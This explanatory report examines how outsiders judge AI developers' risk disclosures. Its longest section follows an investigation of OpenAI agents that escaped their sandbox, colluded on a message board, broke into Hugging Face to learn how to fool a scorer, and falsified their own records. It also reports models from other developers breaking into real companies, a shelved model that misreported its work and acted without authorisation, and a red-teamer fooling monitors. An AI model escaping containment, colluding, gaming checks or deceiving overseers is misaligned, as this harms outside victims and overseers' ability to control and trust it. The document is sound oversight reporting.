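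METR found the reports partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had caught it and passed it on, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR added that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Testers can't rule that out in a pre-release evaluation, since they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

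### Checking the argument in a risk report

When a company publishes a risk report, outsiders can ask whether the report's evidence supports its conclusion. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Anthropic's claim of a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see material that would be withheld from the public.

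In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible (METR, 2026). It considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR's next review is the clearest example of what an outsider can learn by asking for the evidence behind a claim. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development (R&D). The model scored too high on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to still be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around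 it. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

Anthropic had already disclosed part of the background to that sentence in the system card for Opus 4.6, where it reported that five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic had then contacted those five, who by its account had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

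METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the corrected result, which is that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR classed the error as a significant issue but did not think it changed the main conclusion of Anthropic's report.

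The wording of the survey was a more serious problem. Anthropic gave METR the questions, and METR found that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%". If an employee thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, their answer would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low, so even a unanimous result would have proved little.

METR also reported that Anthropic told employees, in the survey's title and opening line, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. It had a similar worry about the follow-up conversations, since Anthropic had contacted only employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no particular reason to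 think that Anthropic had pressed these employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR objected to Anthropic's argument as well as the survey. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction, and that this could lead to the same dangers.

Yet METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, largely because of other evidence. This included its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of science. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the published report alone. Readers who saw only METR's endorsement would not know that it considered Anthropic's published evidence inadequate.

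METR wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, METR dropped its complaint about the miscounted answer because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR's review took about two months, from its start on 6 March to publication on 8 May. Its findings applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model.

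Outside review of the August 2026 risk report also came after publication. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review but had not done so when the report came out. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated R&D section on 5 November. Readers had the report for at least seven weeks before either review appeared.

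### Why METR began to assess whole companies

METR observed that if it had found a serious risk of the kinds it was looking for in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed before it got access. Employees can use a dangerous model, and thieves can steal it, before the company releases it. METR therefore planned regular assessments of each company as a whole, according to its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November.

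METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes what Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared during a pilot in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with some independence. They also described how they monitored those agents and cases they had seen of a model's written reasoning misleading people.

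METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

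This assessment dealt directly with internal use, the subject on which system cards give the least detail. It also disclosed incidents that no public document had mentioned. METR's chart graded incidents by how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. Some of the incidents came from system cards and other public documents, some from METR's own tests, and others from companies' private reports to METR.

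METR found from the incidents and other evidence that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an extreme step to gain long-term power. This is useful evidence about the agents' motives, but it depends on the companies having noticed and reported what their agents did.

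A review of a company can also cover the people and systems that are supposed to catch misbehaviour. A METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, playing an AI trying to get past the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also been monitoring their notes and brainstorming.

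That second finding matters because of how the four companies built their models. METR had learned that none of their most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. A model planning to disable the monitors would therefore have to write the kind of notes that would have given the researcher away. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what its researcher had done. Testing only the monitors would have made the danger look greater than it was, but their weaknesses would not have shown up in a test of the model alone.

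In a report to its funders, METR says its broad and deep access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier work needed. It calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risk from AI development so far.

The pilot still relied on some statements from the companies, such as that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The progress report also combines most of its findings across the companies. It notes that their monitoring varied in quality but does not identify whose was worse, so a customer or regulator could not use the report to choose between the companies.

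METR has since tested monitoring at a second company, OpenAI. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

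## What did an independent investigation add to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Over the next six weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and three outside investigators all published accounts of the attack. Comparing the accounts shows what the investigators found that OpenAI had not disclosed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open access to the internet. For installing software, it gave them Artifactory, a shared package store on its own servers. The agents used Artifactory to leave one another messages, and they exploited flaws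 in it to reach the internet. There they found publicly exposed login credentials, which they used along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break into the company's systems.

### Six accounts in six weeks

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible or which model was involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials.

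Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. On 28 July it added that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The company had recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI had said little about its own side by then. On 28 July, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that he was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had got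 out of their sandbox.

OpenAI explained much of this on 5 August in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. It traced the agents' messages back to May and described how agents had also broken into its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out the events from the video of the talk.

The last two accounts came out together on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom OpenAI had asked to examine the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the two reports are 37 and 91 pages long.

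The table shows which account first gave each of twelve facts, and whether anyone else supported it.

| Fact | First account | Support from another party |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI and the investigators agree |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI and were taking a hacking test | OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face and the investigators agree |
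| The agents wanted the test's solutions | OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face broadly agreed; the investigators found a different main motive |
| Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July | Hugging Face's technical timeline, 27 July | The investigators' evidence agrees |
| OpenAI never intended to release the main model | OpenAI, 28 July | None; the investigators repeat OpenAI's statement |
| Agents had been leaving one another messages since May | OpenAI's talk, 5 August | OpenAI researchers told the investigators much the same |
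| Agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster | OpenAI's talk, 5 August | Outside the investigators' scope |
| OpenAI realised its agents were responsible after asking Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials | OpenAI's talk, 5 August | Outside the investigators' scope |
| OpenAI staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June | OpenAI's report, 26 August | Outside the investigators' scope |
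| Cheating became more common while OpenAI trained the models | OpenAI's report, 26 August | Outside the investigators' scope |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | None; the figures come from OpenAI's records |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | OpenAI's report gives a different motive |

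OpenAI itself disclosed most of the history. The table may still understate the investigators' contribution, because OpenAI said their work had informed its analysis. The investigators had been sending OpenAI drafts since 1 August, so some of their findings may have reached the public through OpenAI's report.

### How follow-up questions improved the evidence

The investigators agreed seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July and began work in its offices that evening. They spent six days there over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack.

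The investigators' most important evidence was transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. OpenAI first gave them about 80. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

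On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but said they were willing to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. At that point, the public report was going to be based on about 285 transcripts.

During the second visit, the investigators asked how OpenAI had picked those transcripts. OpenAI said it had searched for signs of steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like that finds agents that were visibly breaking in, but it can easily miss others that helped them or spent most of their time on something else.

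The investigators then measured how much was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 to an agent. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It also repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

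OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied a fuller set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board during the incident. Some were already in the first set, so the total came to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their test on a new sample of 100 messages, they could link 99 to an agent in the collection. They estimated that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

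The larger set showed that about 700 agents took part, which 285 transcripts, each from a single agent, could not have shown. The investigators could also see who had written and read each message, which let them put events in order. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was part of the name of an agent that had been organising much of the others' work. They had previously thought it was a stage of a joint project.

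OpenAI did not provide the data on 3 August in response to general concerns about completeness. It did so within two weeks, after the investigators had asked how it chose the sample, shown that the sample was missing most of the relevant activity, and described that limitation in a draft for publication. OpenAI said it was inviting them back to address the limitation.

### Hundreds of agents working together

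Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face had opened its technical timeline by describing a single autonomous agent that took thousands of small actions. The Black Hat talk had already revealed that agents were exchanging messages, but the investigators showed how many agents there were and how they divided the work. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the group.

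Agents quickly joined the attack on Hugging Face once it was under way. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. The investigators found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned task, but joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the group's efforts to cheat. The agents also showed a general tendency to help each other. The investigators found between three and six agents that had considered warning a human, but none of them did so.

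Hugging Face's records support the investigators' timing. In noze's chart of the technical timeline, 11 July is by far the busiest day, with 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions. Message board traffic peaked the same day. The first set of records came from Hugging Face's investigation and the second from OpenAI, so the match is independent confirmation.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In its first statement, OpenAI said the motive was to find the test's solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that, as far as the company could infer, the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. In late July, Fortune (2026) also reported that the models were looking for answers.

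Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but they think most of them were after something other than the flags, which were the answers to their tasks. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the target program could not be exploited through the specified flaw. But within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything.

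The agents did not think this would be enough, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they had got each flag. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could fool it. They hoped to find other people's ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face, which might give them clues.

Hundreds of agents had attacked another company to get around this check. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have submitted its flag and passed.

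OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions and trying to steal them from Hugging Face. If that is right, keeping answer keys off the internet would remove their reason for breaking in. But if the agents wanted to understand the scorer, those with impossible tasks would still have a reason to break in, and removing such tasks would do more to prevent another attack.

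The investigators' explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the flags kept going. It need not apply to every agent. OpenAI reports that on 8 July some were asking for any public material about the evaluation, and those agents may well have wanted solutions. The investigators wrote only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer. Their finding corrects the published account, but OpenAI had not adopted it in its own report.

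The two reports agree about the role of impossible tasks. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI's figures support the investigators, who had reached the same explanation by reading what the agents wrote.

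### Can the agents' records be trusted?

The investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contained false entries. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. An earlier search for deception had missed this behaviour, and the investigators found it only on their third visit, when they followed up on some of that search's results.

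OpenAI said that models had tried to tamper with their records, but that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators, or if OpenAI did not count small tests. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about the discrepancy.

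Whether agents alter their chain of thought is important to settle because OpenAI plans to rely more heavily on automated monitoring of its agents' reasoning and actions, and outside investigators rely on the same kind of evidence. One encouraging sign is that the agents showed little interest in altering their chain of thought, and the investigators found no evidence that any agent planned to do so to fool the scorer.

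The two reports agree more closely on whether the agents deceived people. OpenAI found little evidence that agents had tried to get around human reviewers. The strongest examples of deception that the investigators found were aimed at Hugging Face and other outside organisations the agents were attacking, but the investigators could not rule out stronger cases their searches missed.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

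Only OpenAI's report explains what the company's staff knew before the attack and how they responded:

- On 26 May, or around then, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
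- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and put it out of service. The next day, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it with new restrictions.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. The agents had a new message board the following day.

OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. Other staff had identified the board more than a week earlier. Outsiders could not have learned this from the agents' transcripts, because it concerns what staff told one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated the missed warnings as the main news in OpenAI's report.

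The report also changes the meaning of a sentence in OpenAI's first statement, which said its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team responded to an internal alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

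On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and they told Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI's first statement was not false, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that OpenAI had noticed its agents' attack while it was happening. OpenAI's later account is therefore a correction in the sense used here, and OpenAI supplied it itself.

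The company also reviewed how it had trained the models. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded for it. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly shared information with one another when they were not supposed to.

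Some of OpenAI's other findings are more flattering. It said its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also said the instructions and software it uses in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI describes the second result as preliminary, and it built both checks after it knew what had gone wrong. No outsider confirms either claim in these accounts.

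Hugging Face is better placed to check what OpenAI says about the damage. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face has its own logs and could object if those figures were wrong. But the evidence about the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June is inside OpenAI.

### Questions outside the investigation

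The terms of the investigation excluded most of these subjects. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach or the quality of its response.

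The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the test had contributed. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the agreed period, but none of the questions concerned what OpenAI's staff did about them. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's own account for judging whether the company responded responsibly.

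The investigators also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report or its Black Hat talk. Their report and OpenAI's came out on the same day and cover the same attack, so readers could think one had verified the other.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. The marked redactions include some of the background on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They said they stood by their conclusions, though they had been conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

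The investigators included over 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They left out at least one because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

Paraphrasing the agents' words matters most for the question of motive, because the investigators' case depends partly on how agents explained their own actions, often in clipped and ambiguous language. Readers of a paraphrase see the investigators' interpretation and cannot compare it with the original.

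### Relying on AI to investigate AI

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, and the three investigators could not have read more than a small part of them in six days. So they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check.

Hugging Face had also used AI to analyze its logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack commands. It then used an open model on its own machines. The investigators had similar problems with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without the filters. They depended on the company they were investigating for both their data and their main analysis tool.

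The AI agents made several mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It once described an agent deceiving Hugging Face without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but were not confident they would have caught one.

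These problems affect some of the investigators' findings less than others. The count of about 1,200 agents that used the board is the most reliable, because it came from a plain text search of the transcripts. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing. The count of 96 falsified transcripts is probably too low, since the investigators knew of cases that Sol had missed. The finding about motive depends most on interpretation, although the investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with selected parts of the transcripts.

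The investigators also didn't have time to read much of what Sol found when it searched all the transcripts for large joint projects, organised teams and attempts to evade security checks. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, contributing to a sharp drop in activity against Hugging Face.

The investigators also could not be certain that the records were intact. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed or deleted much, because they had seen no successful attempt to delete a message. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts it gave the investigators, who noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

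## What have journalists brought to light?

OpenAI set the terms for the investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack, and those terms excluded what its staff knew beforehand. Journalists don't accept such terms, but they rarely see a company's logs or test its unreleased models, so they depend on people willing to talk or pass on documents.

### How a tip becomes a story

A story of this kind usually starts with a claim from a person or a document. The reporter looks for other evidence and asks the company to respond to the claim. The company may admit it, deny it, decline to comment or not answer.

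In August 2026, people familiar with the matter told The Information, a technology news site, that a Meta model had reached the internet during a security test and broken into another company. One of them said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the company's internal systems, according to the site's article *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that one of its models had reached the internet and exploited a security flaw, according to a CNN report quoted by Willison. The quoted statement supports the account of a break-in but doesn't mention changes to the company's systems, a claim that rests on one unnamed source.

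An admission like Meta's is strong evidence, because the company is in a position to know and has no reason to invent an embarrassing event. The accompanying explanation deserves less trust. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm it used for the test. Irregular told Reuters that the incident was not "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* (Hindustan Times). Both companies were protecting their reputations. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) later cited a source who told Axios that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. The blame may therefore have been more evenly shared than Meta's statement implied.

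The value of a denial depends on how specific it is. A leaked log could disprove a company's claim that a particular model did not reach the internet on a particular day, but hardly any document could disprove its description of a set of complaints as "isolated incidents".

A developer's failure to answer a reporter is weak evidence either way, since it may only mean that the story ran before the company replied. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of a model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, an early Reuters version of the story, said that OpenAI had not immediately responded. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a fuller Reuters version, reported that OpenAI confirmed the story the same day.

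### One testing error, three responses

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during tests that involved Irregular. In a typical test of this kind, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models should not have had internet access, but an error gave it to them. Irregular said the Meta and Google cases had the same cause as the ones Anthropic had described, so the cases differ mainly in how each company handled the news.

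| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Three organisations, the earliest in April | One company; Meta's statement gave no date | Three companies, in May |
| How the company found out | Its own review, on 23 and 24 July | Irregular told it, in late July | Irregular told it, in late July |
| What came just before disclosure | OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face | The Information's report | The Wall Street Journal's questions |
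| Date of disclosure | 30 July | 5 August | 18 September |
| Time from finding out to disclosure | Six days | Two weeks at most | Seven to eight weeks |

None of the three companies had told the public about its break-ins before these dates. For the first few months, this was because nobody had noticed them. Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection until its July review. Its June system card for Mythos 5, one of the models involved, therefore could not have reported the error.

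OpenAI's announcement that its agents had attacked Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to begin its own review two days later. Anthropic published its findings without waiting for a reporter and encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

Google took much longer. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google told the affected companies and federal authorities but at first chose not to tell the public, on the grounds that no damage had occurred. It confirmed the break-ins only after the Journal asked about them. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which an organisation invites researchers to find and report security flaws. The comparison is weak because the three companies had not invited Gemini to look for flaws.

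The Journal, through its questions, brought to light a break-in by Google's model that Google had decided not to disclose. Google had some reason to think that publication could wait, since the affected companies knew and Irregular says it had fixed the problem weeks earlier. But similar break-ins at other companies had already helped prompt a public debate about slowing AI development, and people in that debate didn't know about Google's case.

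The effect of The Information's reporting is less clear. Meta had known about the break-in for two weeks at most, and it told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish "a full retrospective". It might have disclosed the break-in without any press report.

Anthropic's voluntary account is also far more detailed than what Meta and Google told reporters. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Four involved Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

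Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and it ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned early on that uploading the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. A third model, built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped.

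Anthropic judges that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That judgment favours the company, but readers have enough detail to disagree with it. Google gave too little detail for readers to assess its claim that Gemini stopped as soon as it realised it had reached real companies. It did not disclose which version of Gemini it had tested, and its brief statements do not show how long the model continued before it stopped.

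Details can also change as one outlet repeats another's story. The Hindustan Times headline *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes the victims as AI companies, but Google and Irregular had not identified them, and the other reports describe them only as companies.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model has no system card, so the Journal's story was important evidence about what had gone wrong.

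Reuters' summaries of the story attribute its main finding to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and mention no unnamed source. Jain told the Journal that the model had fallen short in tests of whether it follows human intent. She said it had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its work to users.

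The Journal reported more bluntly that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. CNA attributes the finding about deception to the Journal's report, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* attributes it to Jain, who did not use the term in the words Reuters quotes. OpenAI clearly admitted that it had dropped the release and that the model had problems with authorisation and honest reporting. The summaries don't include how often the model deceived anyone, so readers can't compare it with models OpenAI did release.

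A named executive can also have a motive for talking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called that month for slower AI development, and a cancelled release made the company look careful. The story also came out just before OpenAI's developer conference, where the model's absence might have raised questions. OpenAI had more control over this story than it would have had over a leak, but none of this makes Jain's account doubtful, since admitting that a flagship model misreports its own work is damaging.

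A story marked "exclusive" may even come from the company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an earlier model, Astra, and had paused some internal work. This was new safety information, and OpenAI had chosen to tell Axios first.

News agencies gave different reasons for OpenAI's decision in September to pause training of its most capable models. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the Press Trust of India (2026) drew on OpenAI's report and traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

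The timing may explain the difference. OpenAI had disclosed the government cases only hours before the news of the pause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company told the New York Times that agents had targeted sites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A reporter could easily have taken these cases as the reason for the pause.

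The cause matters because an escape on 20 September would mean that OpenAI still couldn't reliably keep its agents off the internet two months after the Hugging Face attack. The Press Trust of India's version is better supported because it gives a date and a specific event from OpenAI's report, although that report is the company's account of its own decision.

### Leaked messages about Meta's Muse agent

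In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can shop, book travel and send emails for its user. Reporters have since obtained several sets of internal documents about it.

The first concerned a security flaw that an outside researcher had reported to Meta. It could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, the private space on Meta's servers that holds the user's emails and files. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* says that The Information had seen an internal incident report rating the flaw at the third-highest of five severity levels. Meta was adding a clearer warning to the app and did not immediately respond to Reuters.

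In October, the news site 404 Media reported that Meta's engineers had found other serious flaws before the launch. At least one could have let an ordinary user access confidential Meta databases, according to UNN's summary of the story, *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, learned of the problems, and security teams worked nights and weekends to fix them in time.

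Internal messages and security documents supported this account. 404 Media's source also called the fixes hasty and claimed that many leading engineers thought a major data breach was inevitable. A source who believes that has a motive to talk and may choose the most alarming documents. The documents are good evidence that the flaws existed, but the prediction of a breach is an opinion. The same facts could also support a more favourable story, in which Meta found dangerous flaws and fixed them before the public could use the product. According to UNN's summary, such a rush before a big launch is not unusual.

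Reuters published a broader investigation on 18 November, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). It was based on internal posts by Meta employees who had used Muse. One man, who usually discussed fishing weather with Muse, received two bank balances that were not his. A woman got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she said she had not given Muse access to other apps.

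Constantin (2026) reported in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that Meta called the cases isolated incidents. Meta also said that many were hallucinations, meaning that the AI had made the information up, and that it had fixed the problem. A spokeswoman added that employees use versions of Muse that differ from the public one, according to Lebanon24's *رسائل وأرصدة مصرفية لا تخص أصحابها.. خلل يلاحق ميوز التابع لـميتا*. If all of this were true, the posts would show little about the risk to ordinary users.

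Reuters tested part of the claim itself, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal*. Its reporters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, and got Muse to read Signal messages. On Android phones, the agent read them through a permission to see notifications that it had received during setup. On Macs, it used accessibility tools and screenshots. iPhones blocked the requests.

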